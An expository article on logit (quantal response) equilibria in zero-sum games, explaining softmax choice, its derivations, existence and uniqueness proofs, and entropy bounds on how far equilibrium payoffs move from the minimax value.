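# Quantal response and logit equilibria in zero-sum games: how softmax play moves the payoff away from the minimax value

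## Zero-sum games, the minimax value and softmax choice

Quantal response equilibrium is a game-theoretic model of players who choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. In its most common form, the logit equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow the softmax formula, also called the logit. The classical theory of two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, assumes that players never err. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with such players, every finite zero-sum game has a single value, which is the payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. When both players use softmax instead, the average payoff can be above, below or equal to that value. The direction and size of the difference depend on the payoffs and on how precise each player is.

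### The payoff matrix and the minimax theorem

A payoff matrix A with m rows and n columns describes a zero-sum game. The row player picks a row while the column player picks a column, and the entry at that position is the amount the column player pays the row player, which the row player tries to maximize and the column player to minimize. The same theory applies to constant-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to a fixed total, because they differ from zero-sum games only by a constant.

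A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, written x for the row player and y for the column player. The expected payoff is x'Ay, the sum of x_i A_ij y_j over all rows i and columns j. The row player's best response to y is any x that maximises this payoff, and the column player's best response to x is any y that minimises it.

A game with two actions a side is enough to show how the value arises.

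| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

If she has to announce a single row first, he picks the column with a zero in that row, and she gets nothing. If he has to announce a single column first, his safer choice is column 2, and she gets 1. Each player therefore does one point better by moving second.

Randomising removes that advantage. Suppose she announces only that she will play row 1 with probability p. Her average payoff is then 2p if he plays column 1 and 1 − p if he plays column 2. He will choose the column that gives her less, so she wants the smaller payoff to be as large as possible. That happens where 2p = 1 − p, at p = 1/3, which guarantees her an average of 2/3. If he plays column 1 with probability q, her average payoff is 2q from row 1 and 1 − q from row 2. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/3, where it is also 2/3, so he can hold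 her to exactly the average she can guarantee.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite payoff matrix:

max over x of min over y of x'Ay = min over y of max over x of x'Ay = v*.

The number v* is the minimax value, and the mixed strategies that guarantee it, x* and y*, are optimal strategies. On the left she commits first, and on the right he does. Cosson and Massoulié (2026) explain in *The value of random zero-sum games* that the theorem therefore means the order of play does not affect the value once mixed strategies are available. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Émile Borel had suspected that some games might have no value even with mixing. For larger matrices, one finds x* by linear programming, choosing x to maximise a number v such that every column yields her at least v.

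Two features of the small game come up again whenever players are imprecise. First, she plays the row with the largest prize only a third of the time, because he would avoid column 1 if she played it more. Second, when he plays y*, both of her rows earn 2/3, so her payoff is the same at any frequency, and she plays one third only to leave him nothing to exploit.

### What exact maximisation asks of a player

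Suppose he plays column 1 slightly too rarely, with probability 0.33. Row 1 then earns her 0.66 and row 2 earns her 0.67, so an exact best responder never plays row 1. If he plays column 1 with probability 0.34, the rows earn 0.68 and 0.66, and she always plays row 1. A change of one percentage point in his play moves her probability of playing row 1 from 0 to 1, even though the rows' payoffs differ by at most 0.02 in these two cases.

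Nash equilibrium, the general solution concept in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, is equally sharp. In a zero-sum game, any pair of optimal strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the size of a payoff difference does not affect the choice in a Nash equilibrium, and players use inferior strategies with probability zero.

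Human judgement is less reliable than that, even in very simple tasks. Psychologists have long asked subjects which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder. The subjects seldom go wrong when one signal is much stronger, but their accuracy falls towards one half as the difference shrinks. There is also a statistical problem, because if a theory gives some action probability zero, one player taking that action once refutes it. For this reason Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, ask for a theory that gives every action some probability, however small, and makes errors rarer the more they reduce the player's payoff. They describe this as replacing best responses with "better responses".

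### The softmax response

Let u_i be the expected payoff of action i, given what the opponent does. A player who responds by softmax chooses action i with probability

p_i = exp(λu_i) / [exp(λu_1) + exp(λu_2) + … ],

where the sum runs over all of that player's actions. For the column player, who wants x'Ay to be small, u_i is minus the amount he expects to pay. The parameter λ is the inverse temperature, or precision; the name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's energy states. With two actions the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−λd)), where d is the payoff of the first action minus that of the second.

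| Payoff advantage of the better action | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.622 | 1 |

At λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs and picks each action with equal probability. At λ = 5 she nearly always chooses an action that is better by a full point, but fails to choose one that is better by a tenth of a point almost four times in ten. The size of the advantage stops mattering only in the limit as λ goes to infinity. In the small game, when the column player raises his frequency of column 1 from 0.33 to 0.34, a softmax row player with λ = 5 raises her probability of playing row 1 from 0.488 to 0.525.

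Adding a constant c to every payoff leaves these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor, exp(λc), which cancels. The minimax value rises by c and the optimal strategies stay the same, so only payoff differences affect the choices of both exact and softmax players. The simplest rule for noisy choice in the psychological literature lacks this property. It makes the probability of an action its payoff divided by the sum of all payoffs. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the worse action has probability 1/3. Adding 10 to both raises that probability to 11/23, nearly a half, although the difference between the payoffs is the same. The rule also breaks down when payoffs are negative. Goeree and colleagues give these two defects as reasons for moving to the exponential form.

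Doubling every entry of A at a fixed λ has the same effect on choices as doubling λ, because λ always multiplies a payoff. The parameter λ therefore has units of one over payoff, so a player with λ = 5 when payoffs are measured in dollars has λ = 0.05 when they are measured in cents. A value such as λ = 5 cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

### Three derivations of the formula

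The oldest derivation of softmax relies on random shocks to a person's valuations. L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person's valuation of each option fluctuates and that the person picks whichever option ranks highest when choosing. In the notation above, the player picks the option with the highest u_i + ε_i/λ, where ε_i is the random shock, instead of the highest u_i. Thurstone assumed normally distributed shocks, which give probit, a close relative of softmax. Softmax follows when the ε_i are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)).

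If the shock to action 1 is z, another action j looks worse than action 1 with probability exp(−e^(−z) · e^(λ(u_j − u_1))). The probability that action 1 looks best is the product of these probabilities over all the other actions, averaged over z using the Gumbel density e^(−z) exp(−e^(−z)). The exponents add up, which leaves the integral of e^(−z) exp(−S e^(−z)), where S is the sum of e^(λ(u_j − u_1)) over all actions, including action 1. This integral equals 1/S, the softmax probability of action 1.

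R. Duncan Luce derived the same family of rules in 1959 without using shocks. He assumed that the relative odds of two options do not change when other options are added, and showed that each option's probability must then be its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Setting the score to exp(λu_i) gives softmax. Daniel McFadden connected the two approaches. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), he reports that independent and identically distributed shocks produce Luce's model if and only if they follow the Gumbel distribution (which he calls the Weibull).

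According to a background paper on the Nobel Prize (2018) website about McFadden's work, λ is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the shocks. For the Gumbel distribution, that standard deviation is about 1.28/λ. If the payoff gap is 1, the standard deviation is larger than the gap at λ = 1 and about a quarter of it at λ = 5. The shocks don't have to be mistakes. McFadden observes that sampling the choices of one person whose tastes fluctuate is formally equivalent to sampling at random from a population whose members have fixed but differing tastes and maximise perfectly.

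A second derivation treats softmax as the exact solution of a modified problem. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, with natural logarithms. It is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log m for m actions, when play is uniform. Suppose a player chooses p to maximise

Σ p_i u_i + H(p)/λ.

Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative with respect to each p_i must equal the same Lagrange multiplier μ, which gives u_i − (log p_i + 1)/λ = μ. So log p_i equals λu_i plus a constant, and p_i is proportional to exp(λu_i). The solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave.

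With payoffs of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, always playing the better action scores 1 on this modified objective, and uniform play scores 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193. The softmax mixture, which puts 0.731 on the better action, scores 1.313. The player receives only 0.731 of that as payoff; the rest is the entropy term. One can read this term as the effort that a more deliberate choice would have required. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay trace the mathematics to E. T. Jaynes's 1957 work on statistical mechanics. They trace its use for an agent who works to control a trembling hand to papers by Dale Stahl (1990) and by Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull (2002).

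Matějka and McKay give the third derivation, partly because they see no clear economic or psychological reason why shocks should follow a Gumbel distribution. Their decision maker does not know the payoffs and can study them in any way she likes before choosing, but she loses κ units of payoff for each unit by which she expects to reduce the entropy of her beliefs. She never does best by collecting two different signals that lead to the same action, because she would give up payoff for a distinction she does not use. Under her best plan, the probability of action i is proportional to exp((u_i + α_i)/κ), where the weight α_i reflects how promising the action looked beforehand. If all the actions looked alike at the outset, the weights are equal and cancel, leaving softmax with λ = 1/κ.

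Here λ is high when information takes little effort to acquire. This derivation fits matrix games less closely than the other two. A player who knows A and correctly anticipates y has nothing left to learn about the payoffs, unless it takes effort to work out the expected payoffs. And a player who starts with a hunch that one action is better will choose it more often than plain softmax predicts.

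### From individual choice to equilibrium

All of this concerns one person facing fixed payoffs, but in a game each player's expected payoffs depend on the other's choice probabilities. Game theorists had used randomness before, but mostly as a disturbance that they then shrank to zero. John Harsanyi did this in 1973 with private payoff shocks, to justify mixed strategies, and Reinhard Selten did it in 1975 with small "trembles", to rule out implausible equilibria.

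Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, kept players' choices imprecise. He required only that the probability of a strategy never fall as its expected payoff rises, and he worked with a version in which probabilities increase linearly with expected payoffs. This linear rule maximises expected payoff minus a quadratic penalty, whereas softmax uses an entropy term. Unlike softmax, the linear rule gives sufficiently bad actions zero probability.

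McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, combined Rosenthal's idea with the statistical models of Luce and McFadden. In their quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to expected payoffs calculated from the other player's actual, noisy choice probabilities. They proved that this equilibrium always exists and that, in the logit version, it approaches Nash equilibria as the errors go to zero. They also estimated the model on data from a range of laboratory games.

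At any finite λ, the optimal strategies and the logit equilibrium can differ, even in a two-by-two game. In the game above, both rows earn 2/3 against y*, so a softmax row player chooses each row half the time instead of with the optimal probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal strategies are therefore not a logit equilibrium of that game.

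## The logit equilibrium of a zero-sum game

Both players respond by softmax with λ = 1 in the game with payoffs 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If the row player plays each row half the time, the column player loses 1 on average with column 1 and 0.5 with column 2, so he plays column 1 with probability 0.378. The row player then earns 0.755 on average with row 1 and 0.622 with row 2, so she raises her probability of row 1 to 0.533. That changes his expected losses, so he adjusts again. The adjustments stop only at the logit equilibrium, where each strategy is the softmax response to the other. In this game, she plays row 1 with probability 0.522 and he plays column 1 with probability 0.362 at equilibrium.

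### Definition and assumptions

For any payoff matrix A, a pair (x, y) is a logit equilibrium if, for every row i and every column j,

x_i = exp(λ1 (Ay)_i) / Σ_k exp(λ1 (Ay)_k),

y_j = exp(−λ2 (A'x)_j) / Σ_l exp(−λ2 (A'x)_l).

Here (Ay)_i is the expected payoff of row i against y, and (A'x)_j is the column player's expected loss from column j against x. Since x and y appear on both sides of the equations, a solution is a fixed point, and in general it has no closed form.

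The model adds noise to players' choices but not to their beliefs. The y in her equation is his actual strategy, including his errors. She needs to know only how often he plays each column, not his λ2 or why he errs. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that if players are in a logit equilibrium, the frequencies in the data estimate their beliefs as well as their behaviour, so an analyst can compute each action's expected payoff without solving the fixed-point equations.

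This combination is demanding because a player who often picks the worse of two rows must still predict the opponent's frequencies exactly. The assumption is easiest to defend for people who have played the game many times. It also seems less odd if the noise comes from random shocks to payoffs. Goeree and colleagues note that the equilibrium is then an ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player knows their own shocks, knows only the distribution of the other's, and maximises exactly.

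### Nash equilibrium, trembles and epsilon-equilibrium

The logit equilibrium above is not a Nash equilibrium, because she could gain 0.04 by always playing row 1, and he could save 0.20 by always playing column 2. Each player also takes the other's errors into account, and this feedback can move play far from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues give the example of the traveler's dilemma, a non-zero-sum game in which two players submit claims and the lower claimant gets a bonus. For some payoffs, the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range of claims, while the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the top.

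Trembles are another way to model error. If each player picks an action uniformly at random 10% of the time and best-responds otherwise, the worse of two actions has a probability of 5%, whether it is worse by 0.01 or by a full point. A softmax player with λ = 5 chooses it 49% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second. In 1992, McKelvey and Palfrey applied payoff-independent trembles to a game with several moves, and in 1994 Harless and Camerer used them to analyse data on individual choices.

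Such trembles would not change how often each action is played in the two-by-two game. If she plays row 1 with probability 0.315 when she is not trembling, her overall probability is still 1/3. He can compensate in the same way, which leaves each player indifferent between the two actions. Softmax players cannot compensate this way, because they play each action half the time unless the payoffs differ.

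An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Every logit equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium, with ε at most the larger of log m/λ1 and log n/λ2, but so are many other pairs. Suppose she plays row 1 with probability 0.30 and he plays column 1 with probability 0.34. She gets 0.68 from row 1 and 0.66 from row 2, while he loses 0.60 with column 1 and 0.70 with column 2. Both players choose their worse action about two-thirds of the time, yet she could gain only 0.014 by deviating and he could reduce his loss by only 0.066. This pair is not a logit equilibrium at any λ, because a softmax player never chooses a worse action more often than a better one.

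### Existence

A logit equilibrium always exists. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point. Ma (2026) gives the proof in a few lines in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*.

The set of all pairs (x, y) of mixed strategies is nonempty, compact and convex. The map sends (x, y) to her softmax response to y and his softmax response to x. It is continuous because expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities and the denominator of the softmax formula is never zero. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives the map a fixed point, which satisfies both equations of the definition. All its probabilities are positive because exponentials are positive.

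This argument does not use the zero-sum property or establish how many equilibria there are. When each player has two actions, we can find the number by graphing their responses. In the running example, let p be her probability of row 1 and q his probability of column 1. Her expected payoff from row 1 exceeds that from row 2 by 3q − 1, so her response p rises with q. His expected loss from column 1 exceeds that from column 2 by 3p − 1, so his response q falls as p rises. A rising curve and a falling curve can cross only once. The two slopes have opposite signs in every two-by-two zero-sum game, unless both curves are flat, because the coefficient of q in her payoff difference is also the coefficient of p in his loss difference.

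### The equilibrium as a saddle point

For larger matrices, the equilibrium is easier to study as the solution of a single optimisation problem. By the entropy derivation of softmax, her response to y maximises x'Ay + H(x)/λ1 and his response to x minimises x'Ay − H(y)/λ2. These are two different functions, so the game with entropy terms does not look zero-sum. However, she has no control over H(y) and he has none over H(x). Subtracting H(y)/λ2 from her objective and adding H(x)/λ1 to his changes neither player's choice, and both then face the same function:

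F(x, y) = x'Ay + H(x)/λ1 − H(y)/λ2.

She wants to maximise F and he wants to minimise it. A logit equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of F, at which she cannot raise F by changing x alone and he cannot lower it by changing y alone.

The first-order conditions confirm this. They have the same form as for a single player facing fixed payoffs, with a Lagrange multiplier for each player, μ for her and ν for him:

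(Ay)_i − (log x_i + 1)/λ1 = μ for every row i,

(A'x)_j + (log y_j + 1)/λ2 = ν for every column j.

Solving them as before gives the two softmax equations of the definition. The nonnegativity constraints never bind, because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The conditions are also sufficient, since F is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y. *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) carries out this derivation with both precisions equal to 1 and uses it to compute the equilibrium.

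The derivation does not require λ1 and λ2 to be equal. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, write F with one temperature for both players but note that their results extend to two. Unequal precision can produce behaviour that equal precision cannot. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors with prizes that depend on the winning move but are the same for both players. A strong player and a weak player then use different strategies in equilibrium, whereas players with equal precision would use identical strategies for any prizes that kept the game symmetric.

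The minimax theorem also holds for F, so maximising and minimising in either order gives the same number. This is the regularised value, which includes the entropy terms and so generally differs from the payoff she receives.

### Uniqueness

A zero-sum game has exactly one logit equilibrium for each pair of positive, finite precisions. The direct proof measures how far apart two supposed equilibria are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q with positive probabilities,

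D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i).

The divergence D(p‖q) is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which is strict unless z = 1. Setting z = q_i/p_i, multiplying by p_i and summing over i gives −D(p‖q) ≤ Σ (q_i − p_i) = 0. The divergence is not symmetric. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.75, 0.25), D(p‖q) is 0.144 and D(q‖p) is 0.131. The proof uses their sum, D(p‖q) + D(q‖p) = Σ (p_i − q_i)(log p_i − log q_i).

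Suppose that (x, y) and (u, w) are both logit equilibria of A, with x and u her strategies and y and w his.

1. Take logarithms of her two softmax equations, subtract one from the other and divide by λ1. For every row i, (log x_i − log u_i)/λ1 = (A(y − w))_i + c, where the constant c comes from the two denominators and is the same for every row.

2. Multiply by x_i − u_i and sum over the rows. The constant drops out because x and u both sum to one, which leaves [D(x‖u) + D(u‖x)]/λ1 = (x − u)'A(y − w).

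3. Do the same with his equations. The minus sign in his exponent carries through, so [D(y‖w) + D(w‖y)]/λ2 = −(x − u)'A(y − w).

4. Add the two results. The payoff terms cancel, leaving [D(x‖u) + D(u‖x)]/λ1 + [D(y‖w) + D(w‖y)]/λ2 = 0.

No divergence can be negative, so all four are zero. Therefore x = u and y = w.

Ma gives this proof for networks in which each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from games with neighbours. All the players' payoffs must add up to zero, but those in any single pairing need not. Ma uses one temperature for everyone, but the proof also works with different temperatures if each player's equation is divided by that player's own λ, as above.

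A zero-sum game can have many optimal strategies and still have only one logit equilibrium. The logit equilibrium also changes smoothly with the payoffs, whereas a small change in the payoff matrix A can make the optimal strategies jump. Ling and colleagues rely on this smoothness to infer payoffs from observed play. But an equilibrium gives only about m + n equations for the mn entries of A, so without further restrictions on A, infinitely many matrices produce the same behaviour.

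### Why other games can have several logit equilibria

If the players have separate payoff matrices A and B, and each maximizes their own payoff, the right-hand side in step 4 becomes (x − u)'(A + B)(y − w). This is zero in a zero-sum game, where B = −A. In other games it can be positive, and then the divergences can be positive too.

In one coordination game, both players get 2 if they both choose the first action, 1 if they both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Each player chooses the first action more often when the other does, so both response curves rise and can cross more than once. If both players have the same λ, there is one logit equilibrium when λ is below about 3.11. At λ = 4 there are three, in which each player chooses the first action with probability 0.9997, 0.235 and 0.024 respectively.

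Only the first of these lies on the curve that begins at uniform play when λ = 0, which McKelvey and Palfrey named the principal branch. The other two lie on a separate curve. As λ decreases, they move together along this curve until they meet at λ ≈ 3.11 and disappear. Bland and Turocy explain that a game has an odd number of logit equilibria at any given λ, except in special cases, and that every curve other than the principal branch connects two Nash equilibria, so it must turn back at some finite λ.

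*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) presents games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, that have a single Nash equilibrium but several logit equilibria at finite precision.

### The path from uniform play towards minimax play

When both players have the same precision λ, a zero-sum game has only one logit equilibrium for each λ. The principal branch therefore cannot turn back and there are no separate branches, so all the logit equilibria lie on one continuous path. In the running example, the path is as follows.

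| λ | Her probability of row 1 | His probability of column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.362 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.311 |
| 5 | 0.389 | 0.303 |
| 20 | 0.346 | 0.323 |
| ∞ | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Neither player moves steadily towards the optimal probability of 1/3 as the precision λ rises. Against uniform play, row 1 earns 1 and row 2 earns 0.5, so at low precision she leans towards row 1, away from her optimal strategy. He leans away from column 1, which contains the large prize. At λ = 2 log 2, about 1.39, he plays column 1 with probability exactly 1/3, so her two rows earn the same and she plays each half the time. At higher precision he plays column 1 less than a third of the time, so row 2 earns more and she shifts towards it. His probability of column 1 falls to about 0.30, then rises back towards 1/3 as her play approaches her optimal strategy.

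Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant changes the λ at each point of the path but not the path itself. If the players have different precisions, raising both while holding the ratio λ2/λ1 fixed gives another path between uniform and minimax play. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, uniform play is the logit equilibrium at every λ, so observed frequencies carry no information about precision.

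*A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) shows how to follow such curves numerically. The software package Gambit includes a program that traces the principal branch, starting from uniform play.

### Games with several moves

A game with several moves also has a matrix form. Each row is a complete plan for what a player will do at every decision point she might reach, and each column is such a plan for her opponent. A player can apply softmax to these plans, or she can apply it separately at each decision point, expecting both her own later choices and her opponent's to be noisy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, proposed the second version and called it agent quantal response equilibrium, because it treats each decision point as if a different agent controlled it.

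Softmax over whole plans and softmax at each move can give different probabilities, even with only one active player. Suppose she can stop and receive 1, or continue and then choose between left, which pays 1, and right, which pays 0. Her three plans (stop, continue and go left, continue and go right) are worth 1, 1 and 0, so with λ = 1, softmax over plans gives stopping a probability of e/(2e + 1) = 0.422. If she instead applies softmax at each move, she expects to go left with probability 0.731 after continuing, so continuing is worth 0.731 to her. Softmax over that value and the 1 from stopping gives stopping a probability of 0.567.

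In both versions, she goes left 73% of the time once she has continued. They differ in the weight they give to continuing at the first move. Softmax over plans gives it the weight e + 1, the same as a single action worth log(e + 1) = 1.313. This is the expected payoff of 0.731 plus 0.582, the entropy of the later choice divided by λ. A plan-level player therefore favours moves that keep more options open, even when some of them are bad.

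The plan-level answer also depends on how plans are counted. If "stop, but go left if I had continued" and "stop, but go right if I had continued" are counted as two plans, the probability of stopping rises to 0.594. To avoid these duplicates, theorists normally use the reduced form of the game, which leaves out instructions for points that the player's own earlier moves make unreachable.

Move-by-move softmax is sensitive to how the options are divided into moves. If stop, left and right were three options in a single choice, the probability of stopping would fall from 0.567 to 0.422, although the available payoffs would be the same. Move-by-move softmax therefore violates invariance, the principle that such inessential changes to a game's presentation should not affect play. McKelvey and Palfrey found that the violations their model predicts match some experimental results that Schotter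 and colleagues published in 1994 on games that differ only in presentation. This is some evidence that the move-by-move version describes how people play. Gambit uses this version by default for games with several moves and offers the plan-level version as an option.

The plan-level version is easier to analyze because it is the logit equilibrium of an ordinary, if very large, zero-sum matrix, so existence, uniqueness and the saddle-point form carry over. Even one-card poker has 2^26 plans per player, about 67 million, but Ling and colleagues proved that one does not need to list them. One can instead replace each player's entropy with a sum over decision points, weighting the entropy of the choice at each point by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. The saddle point of this smaller problem produces the same play as softmax over the reduced-form plans.

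Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, note that the two versions generally give different equilibria. It is easy to prove that the move-by-move version has a unique equilibrium when the players always know the current state of the game and the number of stages is finite. The last stage is a zero-sum matrix game with one logit equilibrium. Its expected payoffs, without any entropy terms, go into the matrix for the stage before, which is again zero-sum, and so on back to the start. Poker can't be solved stage by stage in this way, because the value of a bet depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which in turn depends on the opponent's earlier noisy choices.

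## Three meanings of value, and how far each can move

In the running example, the minimax value is 0.667. When both precisions are 1, the row player receives 0.683 on average at the logit equilibrium, and the saddle function F equals 0.721. If the column player learned her strategy and played an exact best response, he could hold her to 0.478. Each of these last three numbers could arguably be called the value of the game under softmax play, and a statement that is true of one can be false of the others.

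### The payoff, the regularised value and the guarantee

The equilibrium payoff, x'Ay, is what the row player receives on average. Mutual noise helps or hurts a player depending on how it changes this payoff.

The regularised value is F(x, y) = x'Ay + H(x)/λ1 − H(y)/λ2 at the logit equilibrium. *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) proves that games scored this way have a value, and calls it simply the value of the game. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) uses "soft-optimal value" for a variant that penalises each player for departing from a reference strategy. If the reference is uniform play, her penalty is (log m − H(x))/λ1 and his is (log n − H(y))/λ2, so the variant equals F minus log m/λ1 plus log n/λ2. These constants do not affect play, but they dominate F at low precision. As both precisions fall to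 zero, F therefore goes to plus or minus infinity unless the constants cancel, while the variant tends to the payoff from uniform play.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with one player and three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. When the precision λ rises from 1 to 10, the expected payoff plus the entropy term falls from 1.680 to 1.0007. Someone watching only this sum would miss that the expected payoff alone rises from 0.660 to 0.997.

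The guarantee is the smallest entry of A'x, which is what she receives from her logit strategy if he best-responds exactly. It equals v* minus her exploitability. In the running example, her exploitability is 0.188 and his is 0.058. Some papers instead measure how much each player could gain by deviating from the logit equilibrium. Under either measure, the two players' figures add up to 0.246, because the sum is always the largest entry of Ay minus the smallest entry of A'x. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, uses this sum to measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Cen and colleagues call it the duality gap and distinguish it from the regularised gap, which is computed with F and is zero at a logit equilibrium. An algorithm can therefore reduce the regularised gap to zero and still return exploitable strategies.

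### An entropy bound on the equilibrium payoff

A softmax strategy exactly maximises a modified objective, and this limits how far the payoff can move. Let x* be any of her optimal strategies.

1. Against his actual strategy y, her strategy x maximises expected payoff plus entropy divided by λ1. It therefore scores at least as well as x* does: x'Ay + H(x)/λ1 ≥ x*'Ay + H(x*)/λ1.

2. An optimal strategy earns at least v* against anything, so x*'Ay ≥ v*.

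3. Together these give x'Ay ≥ v* − (H(x) − H(x*))/λ1.

The same steps for him, with the inequalities reversed, give an upper bound:

v* − (H(x) − H(x*))/λ1 ≤ x'Ay ≤ v* + (H(y) − H(y*))/λ2.

The comparison in step 1 is standard for linear programs. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, uses it to bound the error from adding an entropy term to a single minimisation problem, and credits the argument to earlier papers. A game requires the comparison twice, because each player's objective depends on the other's strategy.

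In the running example with λ = 1, the payoff is 0.683, and the bounds are 0.611 and 0.685. The upper bound is close to the payoff because his strategy is nearly optimal. The slack in his version of step 1 is exactly D(y*‖y)/λ2, or 0.002, and his version of step 2 holds with equality.

Entropy is never negative and never exceeds the logarithm of the number of actions, so the payoff lies between v* − log m/λ1 and v* + log n/λ2. This cruder range requires no knowledge of either player's strategy. In the same example, it runs from −0.026 to 1.360, which rules out only payoffs above 1.360 in a game whose payoffs lie between 0 and 2.

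The entropy bound also implies that the payoff can rise above v* only if he plays more randomly than every optimal strategy of his, and can fall below v* only if she plays more randomly than every optimal strategy of hers. If uniform play is optimal for her, she cannot play more randomly than that, so the payoff never falls below v* when both players use softmax, whatever their precisions. This is because a softmax player always earns at least as much as uniform play would earn against the same opponent, and here uniform play guarantees her v*. If uniform play is optimal for both players, as in rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is exactly v*.

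### Bounds on the other two quantities

Adding the entropy terms back to the same inequalities bounds the regularised value:

v* + H(x*)/λ1 − H(y)/λ2 ≤ F(x, y) ≤ v* + H(x)/λ1 − H(y*)/λ2.

The crude bound places the regularised value between v* − log n/λ2 and v* + log m/λ1. The maximising player's noise can raise the regularised value by up to log m/λ1, whereas it can lower the payoff by up to that amount. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove this bound for games with many states, in which both players have the same temperature. Their result concerns the regularised value, so reading it as a bound on the payoff would reverse the two sides.

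The bound on her guarantee comes from comparing his softmax strategy with always playing a single column j. Always playing j has zero entropy, so x'Ay − H(y)/λ2 ≤ (A'x)_j. Her strategy therefore guarantees her at least x'Ay − H(y)/λ2. By the same argument, his strategy holds her to at most x'Ay + H(x)/λ1. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that the two exploitabilities add up to at most H(x)/λ1 + H(y)/λ2, which is at most log m/λ1 + log n/λ2.

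### Which optimal strategies softmax play approaches

As both precisions grow, the exploitabilities go to zero, so play approaches the set of optimal strategies. If that set contains more than one pair, the entropy bound also determines which pair play approaches. Since the lower bound on the payoff cannot exceed the upper bound,

H(x)/λ1 + H(y)/λ2 ≥ H(x*)/λ1 + H(y*)/λ2

for every optimal pair (x*, y*). Suppose the precisions grow in a fixed ratio r = λ2/λ1. Multiplying by λ1 gives H(x) + H(y)/r ≥ H(x*) + H(y*)/r. Any limit of play is itself an optimal pair, and by this inequality no other optimal pair has a larger weighted entropy. Any optimal x* can be combined with any optimal y*, so each player's limit must have the highest entropy among that player's own optimal strategies. Strict concavity of entropy leaves one such strategy for each player. The ratio r affects the path but not its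 end point.

The proof works only if the ratio stays between two positive constants. If he becomes infinitely more precise than she is, his entropy drops out of the inequality, which then no longer restricts which of his optimal strategies he approaches.

Suppose the running example has a third row that always pays 2/3. Her optimal strategies are then (p, 2p, 1 − 3p) for p between 0 and 1/3. Among these, entropy is highest when (1 − 3p)³ = 4p³, so p = 1/(3 + 4^(1/3)), or about 0.218. At high precision she therefore plays the three rows with probabilities close to 0.218, 0.436 and 0.346. Leal studies a game with the same optimal strategies.

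The corresponding result for a single optimisation problem is well known. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) states it for moving goods between locations at the lowest total cost, and credits Cominetti and San Martín (1994) with precise asymptotics. *Shannon-and von neumann-entropy regularizations of linear and semidefinite programs* (2025) covers linear programs in general.

Which optimal strategy game-solving algorithms reach is still partly an open question. Leal tested Regularized Nash Dynamics, which solves a series of entropy-regularised games, each centred on the solution of the one before. It reached the highest-entropy optimal strategy in all 162 random matrix games on which both it and a rival algorithm converged. Leal conjectures that this holds in general, but has not proved it, since the algorithm does not exactly follow the path of logit equilibria.

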